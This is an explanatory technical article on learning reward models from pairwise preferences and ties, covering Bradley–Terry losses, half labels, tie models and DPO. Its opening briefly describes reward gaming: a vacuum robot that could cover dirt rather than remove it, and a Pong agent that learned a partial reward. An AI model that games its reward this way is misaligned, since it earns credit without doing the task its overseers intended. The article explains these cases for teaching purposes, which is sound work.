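# Learning reward models from equal-preference judgements and from single preferences when teachers are noisy or ambiguous

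## What does a teacher's judgement teach a reward model?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as the controller of a simulated robot) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts towards behaviour that earns more. A reward model is a learned function that scores the agent's behaviour, replacing a reward written by hand. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where a programmer would need to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A rough substitute is risky because the agent may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for removing all the dirt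 but detects dirt only through its camera, so it may simply cover the dirt up.

Preference-based reinforcement learning learns the reward from comparisons. A teacher, either a person or a program, judges which of two short clips of behaviour is better. Each clip, called a segment, is a run of the agent's states and actions. Christiano and colleagues found that their human judges could give consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. Most research in the area concerns single preferences, where the teacher chooses one segment over the other. A teacher may also answer that the two are about equally good, but researchers have paid much less attention to what a reward model can learn from that answer.

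### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues' system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. The second picks pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and sends them to the teacher. The third uses supervised learning to refit the reward model to all the judgements collected so far, and the refitted model then scores the agent. Later algorithms keep this design, though some alternate between agent learning and reward learning.

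Judging the clips takes little human time. The clips lasted one to two seconds, contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, and a whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. On a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 judgements were enough to train agents that performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The teacher has to keep judging new clips throughout training, because early clips show an agent that can barely move, and judgements on them reveal little about competent behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all the comparisons at the start. On the video game Pong, the resulting reward model sometimes captured only part of the true reward, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

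Someone also has to decide which pairs the teacher sees. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on resampled versions of the data and showed the teacher the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From a choice to a number

The reward model assigns a number to every step of a segment, and the numbers add up to a total for the segment. The teacher supplies no numbers at all. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap: the learned reward of segment A minus that of segment B. The model then gives the probability that the teacher prefers A as the logistic function of the gap, written σ(Δ):

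P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

If Δ = 1, then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the model predicts that the teacher will choose A 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when Δ = 0 and 95% when Δ = 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference training for language models, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trains on it. The size of the gap represents how consistently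 the teacher is predicted to choose the same option. If A scores 1 higher than B, the teacher is predicted to pick A about 73 times when shown the same pair a hundred times.

To fit the reward model, the learner compares these forecasts with the teacher's actual answers. It writes each answer as a pair of target probabilities, y(A) and y(B), which are 1 and 0 if the teacher chose A and 0 and 1 if the teacher chose B. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts:

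loss = −[ y(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

For a single preference, one of the two terms is zero. If the teacher chose A, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which is 0.31 when Δ = 1. If the teacher chose B, the loss at the same Δ is 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the judgement changes the gap. Its magnitude is 0.27 if the teacher chose A, as predicted, and 0.73 if the teacher chose B, so a judgement that contradicts the reward model changes it more than one that confirms it.

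A single preference doesn't show how much better the winner was, or which moments in the clip led the teacher to prefer it. The loss −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches zero, so training on a lone preference for A always widens the gap, whether A was slightly or enormously better. Only other comparisons, conflicting answers or regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values) can stop the gap from growing. The formula also uses only the total for each segment, so the learner has to work out from many overlapping comparisons which moments mattered. Longer clips each carry more information but less per frame, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues chose short ones.

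Preference training of language models uses the same comparison. A labeller chooses between two answers to one prompt, and the reward model (usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one score) trains on the loss −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as β · log(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference model. It uses the same loss, with Δ now the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's.

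### The answers a teacher can give

In the 2017 experiments, contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for "tie", and down for "can't tell". *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, allows the same four answers.

| Answer | Training target (A, B) | What happens to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) | the gap Δ moves up |
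| B is better | (0, 1) | the gap Δ moves down |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | the gap Δ moves towards zero |
| Skip | none | nothing: the learner discards the pair |

The target (0.5, 0.5) is a half label. It is the simplest way to train on a tie, and researchers have since proposed others.

Many interfaces offer less than this. Lambert describes two scales for comparing a pair of answers from a language model. One has five points, running from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. The other has eight points and no middle, so the labeller must favour one answer. Projects that collect these finer grades commonly reduce them to a win or loss before training the reward model. Arena, a public site where visitors judge two chatbots side by side, has a tie button. In the older reinforcement learning literature, Wirth and colleagues list strict preferences as a common simplification,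 which assumes that exactly one member of every pair is better.

### Equal value, a teacher who cannot tell, and a teacher who errs

Ties, doubts and mistakes in a teacher's feedback have different causes, and the learner needs to handle each differently.

Two behaviours have equal value when the true reward is the same for both, whether or not anyone is watching. In one of the 2017 tasks, which was to keep a pendulum pointing up, contractors were instructed to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen. Two fallen pendulums are equally bad, so a reward model is right to give them the same score.

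A teacher may also be unable to tell two behaviours apart, either because a real difference is too small to see or because the clip is hard to read. The same pendulum instructions told contractors to expect many "can't tells" in which the pendulum had swung off the side of the screen and they had no idea how well it was doing. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent failed to get past the first level with human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Wirth and colleagues add that a teacher may be judging by several criteria at once. If one robot walks faster and another holds itself more upright, there may be no overall ranking to report. The contractors' instructions dealt with some of these cases in advance by ranking the criteria. For the one-legged Hopper robot, movement to the right came first, and height broke the tie.

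A noisy teacher sometimes picks the worse of two behaviours, through a slip of the finger or a misreading of the clip. An ambiguous teacher cannot or will not choose between behaviours whose values are close. If allowed to, the ambiguous teacher answers "equal" or skips the pair, which adds no false preference to the data. Otherwise the teacher has to guess, and about half of those guesses will be wrong.

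Under the Bradley–Terry model, wrong answers are frequent when the gap is small and become rarer as it grows. This describes a teacher comparing two similar clips fairly well, but it doesn't account for accidental key presses, which happen on obvious pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of choosing A becomes 0.9 · σ(Δ) + 0.05, which is 71% at Δ = 1 and never rises above 95%. The change matters most when the teacher slips on an easy pair. Suppose the reward model scores A higher than B by 6 and the teacher presses the key for B. The loss is 6.0 without the allowance, large enough for one careless answer to alter the model substantially, and just under 3 with it.

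Lee and colleagues gave their simulated teachers a separate setting for each of these behaviours, so an experimenter can switch on one without the others. They then ran two standard algorithms with each kind of teacher. In these simulations, wrong answers did much more harm than ties or skipped pairs. Both algorithms did fairly well when the teacher was perfect, declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly when it could name the wrong segment, whether through outright mistakes or through random choice between close segments.

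The tie key, however, does not separate segments of exactly equal value from segments whose difference the teacher can't see. Contractors were told to press it "if both clips look about the same to you", so both kinds of pair are labelled (0.5, 0.5), and the label doesn't show which kind of pair it came from. If the difference is small, this does little harm, because a gap of zero is nearly correct. But if the teacher could not make out a clip, the true gap might be anything, and a (0.5, 0.5) label would be unjustified. This is an argument for keeping "can't tell" as a separate answer and discarding those pairs.

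### An old option, little tested

The modern form of the method has included training on ties from the start. Christiano and colleagues gave each equal judgement a label of one half and used the same cross-entropy loss as for other judgements. Ties occurred regularly in their Atari experiments with a simulated teacher, because points are rare in some of these games and two clips often both scored zero. They wrote in a footnote that ties still give the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common", and that ties never made up a large majority of their data.

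They did not quantify "too common". Their ablation study, which removes or replaces parts of a system to see what each contributes, tested six changes: picking pairs at random, using one reward model instead of several, collecting all judgements at the start, dropping the regularisation penalty, cutting segments to a single step, and replacing comparisons with true scores. No run removed the ties or varied their number, so the footnote is based on the authors' experience with the system.

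Four years later, Lee and colleagues found that, on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, a simulated teacher that called near-equal segments equal produced better agents than one that always named the true winner. This is a little surprising, since the second teacher never makes a mistake. The result hints that equal judgements can help, but it was one observation in a broad benchmark, and skipping queries also helped on that task, so it does not establish that the half labels themselves caused the improvement. In 2024, Liu, Xu and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Type Preference Learning* that existing methods still learned mostly from single preferences and neglected the possibility that teachers would call two behaviours equal.

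## What does an equal judgement say that a single preference does not?

The difference is easiest to see in a simple reward model that multiplies each of a few features of a segment by a weight and adds up the results. Learning the reward then means finding the weights. If w is the list of weights and d is the features of segment A minus those of segment B, the reward gap is Δ = w·d, the sum of each weight times the matching difference.

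Every answer from the teacher rules out some weights. The weights for which w·d = 0 form a flat surface through the origin (a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three). If the teacher prefers A, then w·d > 0, so the true weights lie on one side of this surface and half of all possible weights remain. If A and B have exactly equal value, then w·d = 0 and the true weights lie on the surface itself. This is a much tighter condition because the equation leaves one fewer weight free to vary.

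If the teacher also answers "equal" whenever the difference is below some equality threshold δ, the condition becomes −δ < w·d < δ, and the true weights lie in a band around the plane. The band extends δ/‖d‖ on each side of the plane, so it is narrower the more the two segments differ. If the segments are nearly identical, the band is so wide that almost any weights fit, and showing the same segment twice rules out nothing.

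The same geometry applies to some language models. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a normalising term. They note that DPO then amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, which are the d above. For a neural network, the geometry is only approximate. A tie still requires equal totals for the two segments, but its effect on the scores of other segments depends on the network.

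### A robot with two features

Suppose the features are (progress, height) and the true weights are (1, 0), so only progress counts. The teacher compares a segment with features (2, 1) to one with features (1, 0) and prefers the first. The feature difference is d = (1, 1), so the learner can conclude that w₁ + w₂ > 0. The true weights satisfy this condition, but so do (0, 1), which reward height alone, and (−1, 2), which penalise progress. The preferred segment had more of both features, so the preference doesn't show which one the teacher values.

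Next the teacher compares (1, 3) with (1, 0). The robot made the same progress in both but jumped much higher in the first. The true reward is 1 for each, and the teacher answers "equal". The difference is now d = (0, 3), so 3w₂ = 0 and height has no weight. Putting w₂ = 0 into the first condition gives w₁ > 0. Together, the two answers determine the direction of the weights but not their scale.

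| Weights (progress, height) | Gap on the preferred pair (must be above 0) | Gap on the tied pair (must be 0) | Fits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | no |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 6 | no |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | no |

More single preferences would also narrow the choice. If the teacher prefers (2, 0) to (1, 1), then w₁ > w₂. Together with the first preference, this means that progress must count for more than height, whether height counts for or against. Further comparisons that trade progress against height would narrow the range of possible weights, but no finite list of strict preferences can fix their direction exactly, because inequalities that hold for the true weights also hold for any weights close enough to them. An exact tie gives an equation, which most small changes to the weights would break. With n features, n − 1 exact ties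 and one single preference are enough to fix the direction, provided that no tie is implied by the others.

A threshold loosens the constraint on w₂. If δ = 0.3, the tie on (0, 3) means that w₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1. The preference now gives w₁ + w₂ > 0.3, since the teacher would have called a smaller difference equal. Height can then count for up to half as much as progress, instead of nothing, but the two judgements together still exclude both bad candidates that the preference alone allowed.

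The tied pair was useful because its two segments matched on the relevant feature and differed on the irrelevant one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding such pairs to the training data to make a model rely less on spurious features, but whether this improves generalisation has to be tested by experiment.

### Ties alone cannot show which way is better

Without the single preference, the weights (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0) fit the tie equally well. The first is correct, the second gives every behaviour the same score, and the third rewards the robot for going backwards.

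Collecting more ties cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. If the weights w satisfy w·d = 0, so do −w, and the band around the plane is symmetrical in the same way. Any set of ties that fits a reward function therefore fits its negative too. This is true of neural networks as well as linear models, because reversing the sign of every score leaves equal totals equal.

A constant reward also satisfies every tie. If every step earns the same amount, any two segments of equal length have the same total, whatever happens in them. A learner that trains only on ties can reach the lowest possible loss with this reward, but an agent can learn nothing from it. More training on ties cannot move the learner away from it either. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) note in their analysis of DPO that a tie affects the model only through the gap the model currently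 assigns to the pair, so training on the tie changes nothing if that gap is already zero. An experiment that trained on ties alone, discussed later, gives some evidence of how far this holds in practice.

So ties can remove features from the reward, but at least one single preference has to supply the direction.

### Why "equal" is not transitive

If A has exactly the same value as B, and B the same as C, then A has the same value as C. A teacher's equal judgements do not have to follow this rule. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference without it, on the grounds that people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Given 401 cups that range from one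 cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, this person will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

Luce called the resulting pattern of preferences a semiorder. Suzuki states a theorem of Scott and Suppes that a teacher's preferences over a finite set of options form a semiorder exactly when there is a score u and a positive threshold δ such that the teacher prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. Preferences are transitive under this rule because two score differences that each exceed δ add up to more than 2δ. Ties need not be transitive, because two differences below δ can add up to more than δ.

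Suppose a teacher with a threshold of δ = 0.1 compares ten behaviours whose true rewards are 0, 0.09, 0.18 and so on up to 0.81. Each behaviour ties with its neighbours because their rewards differ by only 0.09. But the first and last differ by more than eight times the threshold, so the teacher would have no trouble choosing between them.

If the learner sees only the nine neighbouring pairs and reads each tie as exact equality, each behaviour must score the same as the next. All ten then get the same score, even though the true scores of the first and tenth differ by 0.81. If the behaviours differ only in progress, each pair has d = 0.09, and the exact reading forces the weight on progress, w₁, to zero, although progress is the only thing that matters. The band reading requires only that 0.09 · w₁ is below 0.1 in size, which allows any w₁ up to 1.11, including the true value of 1.

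Preferences between more distant behaviours prevent most of this damage. With just the first three behaviours, the teacher calls both neighbouring pairs equal and prefers the third behaviour to the first. No reward fits all three answers exactly if ties mean equality, but the cross-entropy loss with half labels does not require an exact fit. Minimising it gives a gap of about 0.76 between neighbours and 1.51 between the ends, so the learned reward ranks the three behaviours correctly and gives an 82% probability that the teacher will prefer the third to the first. The danger is greatest when the training pairs are all close together, for example when both clips come from an agent whose behaviour has barely changed.

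The theory also gives a rough check on what a teacher means by "equal". One condition for a semiorder is that if the teacher prefers A to B and B to C, then any fourth option D must either lose to A or beat C, because A and C are more than 2δ apart and D cannot be within δ of both. A clip that the teacher could not make out might tie with all three. This would violate the condition and suggest that the teacher pressed "equal" because they couldn't tell. A single mistaken answer can produce the same pattern, so the check needs more than one example to be convincing.

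Luce's theory also allows the threshold, or just noticeable difference, to depend on the level of utility. For example, a teacher might notice a small improvement in a robot that can barely stand but miss an improvement of the same size in one that already runs well.

### What comparisons can identify, and what ties add

Even with unlimited comparisons, a learner cannot fully determine the reward, and how much stays unknown depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given infinite data.

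If the teacher errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a known level of noise, the learner can show the same pair many times, observe the proportion P of answers that favour A, and recover the gap as log(P / (1 − P)). For example, a proportion of 90% means a gap of 2.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner can also compare clips of any length, including an empty one, it can recover the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. If it sees only complete runs from a starting state, there is one further kind of change to the reward that it cannot detect, called potential shaping. This assigns a credit to each state and adds to each step's reward the next state's discounted credit minus the current state's credit. Over a whole run, all the credits cancel except the one at the start, so if all starting states have the same credit, the change affects neither the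 comparisons nor the best policy.

A teacher who never errs reveals less than a noisy one, because the answers show how outcomes rank but not how far apart their values are. For example, one reward function might value three outcomes at 0, 1 and 3, and another might value them at 0, 2 and 3. A teacher who never errs would make the same choice between any two of these outcomes under either function. But an even chance of the best and the worst outcome is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than the middle outcome under the first function and worse under the second. An agent whose actions have random effects has to make choices of this kind, so Skalse and colleagues say that error-free comparisons are insufficient for finding an optimal policy in such environments. They also warn that the stronger result for noisy teachers depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

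When all clips have equal length, neither preferences nor ties can reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. This matters if an episode can end early, because a bonus for every step encourages the agent to prolong the episode and a penalty encourages it to finish. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that preferences based on total reward may fail to identify a reward function equivalent to the true one when runs of different lengths are possible from the same state. Such preferences can also fail to do so when they contain no noise or when each clip is a single step.

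How much an equal judgement adds depends on the teacher. If the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, it adds nothing, because a learner can identify an equal pair from forced choices that split evenly. With limited data, one equal judgement can replace many forced choices. Even a hundred forced choices that split 50–50 leave a plausible range of roughly 40% to 60% for the true proportion, which corresponds to reward gaps between −0.4 and 0.4. How useful an equal judgement is on average also depends on how often teachers give one.

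If the teacher makes no errors but has a threshold δ for telling outcomes apart, ties provide a unit of distance, which preferences alone lack. With δ = 1.5, outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3 produce a tie between the lower two, while outcomes worth 0, 2 and 3 produce a tie between the upper two, so the teacher's answers now distinguish the two reward functions. The economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) make the same point about people's utilities in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, where they argue that just noticeable differences determine utility functions almost uniquely.

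In the example of ten behaviours, each of the nine ties means that two neighbours differ by less than 0.1, so the first and last differ by less than 0.9. The teacher also prefers the third behaviour to the first, the fifth to the third, the seventh to the fifth and the tenth to the seventh, each by more than 0.1, so the first and last differ by more than 0.4. A learner that knows δ can therefore infer that the difference is between 0.4 and 0.9; the true value is 0.81. A learner that treats ties as exact equality discards this information. If the learner doesn't know δ, it can infer the distances only as multiples of δ.

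All of these conclusions assume that the teacher compares total reward, and Knox and colleagues give an example where that is doubtful. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, two segments of two steps each total −2, even if one heads straight for the goal and the other consists entirely of poor moves. Knox and colleagues suspect that people would prefer the first. They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, and found that regret predicted human preferences in a grid-world task better than total reward did. A simulated teacher that adds up rewards would label these two segments equal, and the learner would infer from the tie that heading for the goal is worth no more than heading away from it.

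## How is a reward model trained on an equal judgement?

The loss for a single preference requires a winner, so it can't be applied directly to a tie. There are five ways to handle a tied pair: discard it, train on a half label, penalise the squared reward gap, enter the pair as an ordinary preference (with the winner chosen at random, or once each way round), or replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives ties their own probability. All but the first move the reward gap Δ towards zero. These four differ in how strongly they do so at small and large gaps, and in whether many ties can outweigh the single preferences.

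### Discarding the tie

Language-model developers commonly discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The Llama 3 developers trained on pairs in which labellers had marked one response as better or significantly better, and dropped pairs of similar responses. The Qwen2 team sampled several responses to a prompt and kept only the best and the worst, so near-ties rarely reached the training set.

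Discarding an "equal" judgement is safe if the teacher gave it only because a clip was unreadable. If the two behaviours really were equal, discarding the judgement wastes the teacher's time and loses the constraint that Δ should be zero.

### The half label

The half label keeps the cross-entropy loss used for single preferences and changes only the target, to (0.5, 0.5). Since P(A preferred to B) is σ(Δ) and P(B preferred to A) is σ(−Δ), the loss on a tie is

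loss = −½ ln σ(Δ) − ½ ln σ(−Δ)

= ½ ln[(1 + e^(−Δ)) · (1 + e^Δ)]

= ½ ln[(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2))²]

= ln(2 cosh(Δ/2))

where ln is the natural logarithm and cosh x, the hyperbolic cosine, is (e^x + e^(−x))/2. The third line follows because both products multiply out to 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

This curve is symmetrical, with its lowest point at Δ = 0. For small gaps it is close to the parabola ln 2 + Δ²/8. At Δ = 1, the parabola gives 0.818 and the exact loss is 0.813. For large gaps the loss is approximately |Δ|/2, so at Δ = 10 it is 5.0, while the parabola would give 13.2.

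The slope of the loss is ½ tanh(Δ/2), or equivalently σ(Δ) − ½, the predicted probability minus the target. It is 0.23 at Δ = 1 and never exceeds 0.5. Moya and colleagues derive the same expression for DPO in *Selective Tie Learning*. In their linear setting, a tie changes the weights by this slope times DPO's constant β times the feature difference between the two answers, so it affects only the weights of features on which the answers differ.

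The lowest possible loss on a tie is ln 2, or about 0.69. If half of a training set is ties, the average loss cannot fall below about 0.35. Losses are therefore not comparable between training sets with different shares of ties, and a loss may stop falling early only because the set contains many ties.

DPO measures an answer's reward relative to the reference model, so a reward gap of zero (Δ = 0) means that the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is the same as in the reference model, not that the answers are equally likely. If the reference model was three times as likely to write A as B, a model that fits the tie perfectly is still three times as likely to write A. Chen and colleagues point out that ties act as regularisation because they keep the trained model near the reference model on those pairs. A tie can therefore stop DPO from adding a new bias towards one of two equally good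 answers, but it does not remove a bias that the reference model already had.

### Giving the tie a winner

Most DPO software accepts only pairs with a winner and a loser. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, keep that format and the loss function unchanged. They either pick the winner of a tied pair at random or enter the pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. A later section examines their proposal to use these balanced labels as a remedy for spurious features.

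A learner can enter a tie as two records, one preferring each option, with losses −ln σ(Δ) and −ln σ(−Δ). Their average is ln(2 cosh(Δ/2)), exactly the half-label loss. The only difference is that each tie now takes up two records, so it counts twice as much as a single preference in an average over all records unless the learner halves its weight.

When the winner of a tie is picked at random, the slope is σ(Δ) − 1 if A is picked and σ(Δ) if B is picked, each with probability one half. At Δ = 1 these slopes are −0.27 and 0.73, the same as for any single preference, and their mean is 0.23, the same as with the half label. If a model favours A, its reward gap therefore shrinks more when B is picked than it grows when A is picked. Thornley and colleagues attribute this to the convexity of the loss.

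The random label is correct on average but noisy. Its two possible slopes always differ by 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5 whatever the gap Δ. Averaging over 100 ties with Δ = 1 reduces the noise to 0.05, which is small enough compared with the mean slope of 0.23. With Δ = 0.1, the mean slope is only 0.025, and it takes about 400 ties to reduce the noise to that size.

The equivalence also holds only over many tosses. If the learner tosses once per pair and then trains on the same labels repeatedly, a large enough network can memorise each outcome and keep widening the reward gap. Tossing again on each pass avoids this, as does using the half label. The half label is better where the training code allows it, because it has the same expected effect without the noise.

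Making a teacher name a winner between two equally good answers can bias the reward model. If the teacher picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the longer answer, instead of zero. Thornley and colleagues warn of this problem in their discussion of training on very slight preferences, where irrelevant features are likely to sway the choice between two nearly equal answers.

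### A squared penalty on the gap

Liu and colleagues treat ties as a separate learning task in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*. Their loss for a tie is the squared difference between the two segments' predicted rewards, Δ², multiplied by a weight w, while the loss for single preferences has a weight of 1. They tested four existing algorithms on ten simulated control tasks and used w = 0.05 in 34 of the 40 combinations and values from 0.01 to 0.04 in the other six.

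They present the penalty as a remedy for the Bradley–Terry predictor's inability to handle ties. The predictor does give a tie no probability, but the ordinary loss can still train on one with a half label. The penalty changes the slope, which becomes 2wΔ and grows without limit as Δ grows.

| Gap Δ | Slope with a half label | Slope with a squared penalty, w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
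| 5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The half label pulls the gap toward zero more strongly than the penalty does until the gap reaches about 4.9, after which the penalty pulls harder. The two would have the same curvature at zero if w were 1/8. Liu and colleagues' usual setting is smaller, so for small gaps the half label's pull is about 2.5 times as strong as the penalty's.

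Which shape is better depends on why tied pairs have large gaps. The penalty corrects the reward model faster when the model is wrong, but does more damage when the tie is wrong because the teacher could not make out one of the clips. A single preference's slope never exceeds 1, so under the penalty, one mistaken tie with a gap of 20 would outweigh a single preference that contradicts it, even if the two counted equally in the average. The half label limits each tie's slope to half the maximum for a single preference.

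These figures take Δ as the difference between total rewards. Liu and colleagues define the penalty using a segment's predicted reward but do not specify whether that is the total or the average over its steps. For segments of 50 steps, using the average would divide the penalty by 2,500 and reduce its slope at Δ = 10 to 0.0004.

### Pooled and separate averages

The slope for one tie is only part of its effect, because the learner averages over many judgements. Lee and colleagues put ties and single preferences into one dataset and average over all of it. Liu and colleagues average the loss on ties and the loss on single preferences separately, and then add the two. If p is the share of ties, then

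pooled loss = (1 − p) · (mean loss on single preferences) + p · (mean loss on ties)

separate loss = (mean loss on single preferences) + w · (mean squared gap on ties)

Suppose a teacher gives 400 judgements, of which 380 are ties and 20 are single preferences. Only the single preferences show which behaviour is better, but in the pooled average each judgement has a weight of 1/400, so they make up 5% of the total weight. In the separate average, each single preference has a weight of 1/20 and each tie has a weight of 0.05/380, so one single preference weighs as much as all 380 ties together. If there are instead 20 ties and 380 single preferences, each tie has a weight of 0.05/20 and each single preference 1/380, which are nearly the same. Separate averaging keeps the total weight of the ties at 0.05, however many there are.

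The dilution is easiest to see when tied pairs differ slightly. Suppose the reward model has a single parameter, g. Every preferred pair has a gap of g, and every tied pair has a gap of 0.1g, which is too small for the teacher to report. Training on single preferences alone would make g grow without limit, but the ties keep it finite. With half labels and a pooled average, the loss is lowest at g = 4.5 if half the judgements are ties and at g = 2.2 if 95% are. With the squared penalty and separate averages, it is lowest at g = 5.2 in both cases.

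In this small example, the learned reward always ranks the behaviours correctly, and the difference would not affect an algorithm that rescales the reward. More can go wrong with a neural network. If the loss also includes a fixed penalty on large parameters, reducing the weight of the single preferences twentyfold lets that penalty dominate, and the learned reward can end up nearly flat. Separate averaging guards against this, but it gives full weight to any mistakes in the few single preferences.

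Separate averaging does not require a squared penalty. A learner could also average half-label losses over the ties alone and choose a weight for that average. Liu and colleagues' method differs from the pooled half label in both the shape of the loss and the averaging, so comparing the two methods cannot by itself show which change caused a difference in results.

### Giving ties a probability of their own

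Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of the two possible preferences add up to 1, so the model assigns no probability to a tie. Statisticians extended the model to three outcomes decades ago, and Chen and colleagues incorporated two of these extensions into DPO.

Rao and Kupper (1967) started from a judge whose perception is not sharp enough to detect small differences. The judge perceives the true gap plus some random noise, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. The threshold is ln θ, where θ is at least 1, and the probabilities are

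P(A better) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ · e^(r_B)) = σ(Δ − ln θ)

P(B better) = σ(−Δ − ln θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · σ(Δ − ln θ) · σ(−Δ − ln θ)

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. When θ = 1 the threshold is zero, ties have no probability, and the Bradley–Terry model returns. The model is a noisy version of Luce's threshold rule from the previous section, with ln θ in the place of δ.

With θ = 2, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third at Δ = 0. At Δ = 2, P(A better) = 1/(1 + 2e^(−2)) = 0.79 and P(B better) = 1/(1 + 2e²) = 0.06, which leaves 0.15 for a tie.

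Davidson (1970) began with a different requirement. In the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's is e^Δ. Davidson wanted to keep that ratio, which Rao and Kupper's model does not, and to make the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With a parameter ν that is zero or more, this gives

P(A better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν · e^(−Δ/2))

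P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−Δ/2) · P(A better)

and P(B better) is what remains. With ν = ½ the three outcomes are again equally likely at Δ = 0, but ties become rare more slowly as the gap grows.

| Gap Δ | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 (A better, tie, B better) | Davidson, ν = ½ (A better, tie, B better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2 | 79%, 15%, 6% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 4 | 96%, 3%, 1% | 87%, 12%, 2% |

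With either model, the learner minimises −ln of the probability of the teacher's answer. For a tie, the Rao–Kupper slope is σ(ln θ + Δ) − σ(ln θ − Δ). With θ = 2 this is 0.42 at Δ = 1 and close to 1 at Δ = 10, about twice the half label's slope. The Davidson slope is ½ sinh(Δ/2) / (cosh(Δ/2) + ν), where sinh x is (e^x − e^(−x))/2. With ν = ½ it is 0.16 at Δ = 1 and 0.50 at Δ = 10. As ν approaches zero it becomes ½ tanh(Δ/2), which is the half label's slope. The half label is therefore the limiting case of Davidson's model in which the teacher hardly ever declares a tie, an unlikely assumption for a dataset with many ties.

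### How these models tolerate small gaps

In both models a tie is most probable at Δ = 0, so a tie alone moves the gap to zero, just as a half label does. The tolerance appears when the reward model has to fit both ties and single preferences. A larger θ flattens the loss on ties near zero, where the slope is roughly 2θ/(1 + θ)² times Δ, or 0.44Δ for θ = 2 and 0.17Δ for θ = 10. It also gives single preferences a stronger effect on the gap, because a teacher with a high threshold names a winner only when the difference is substantial. At Δ = 0, the slope of the loss on a single preference has a magnitude of 0.67 for θ = 2 and 0.91 for θ = 10, compared with 0.5 under Bradley–Terry.

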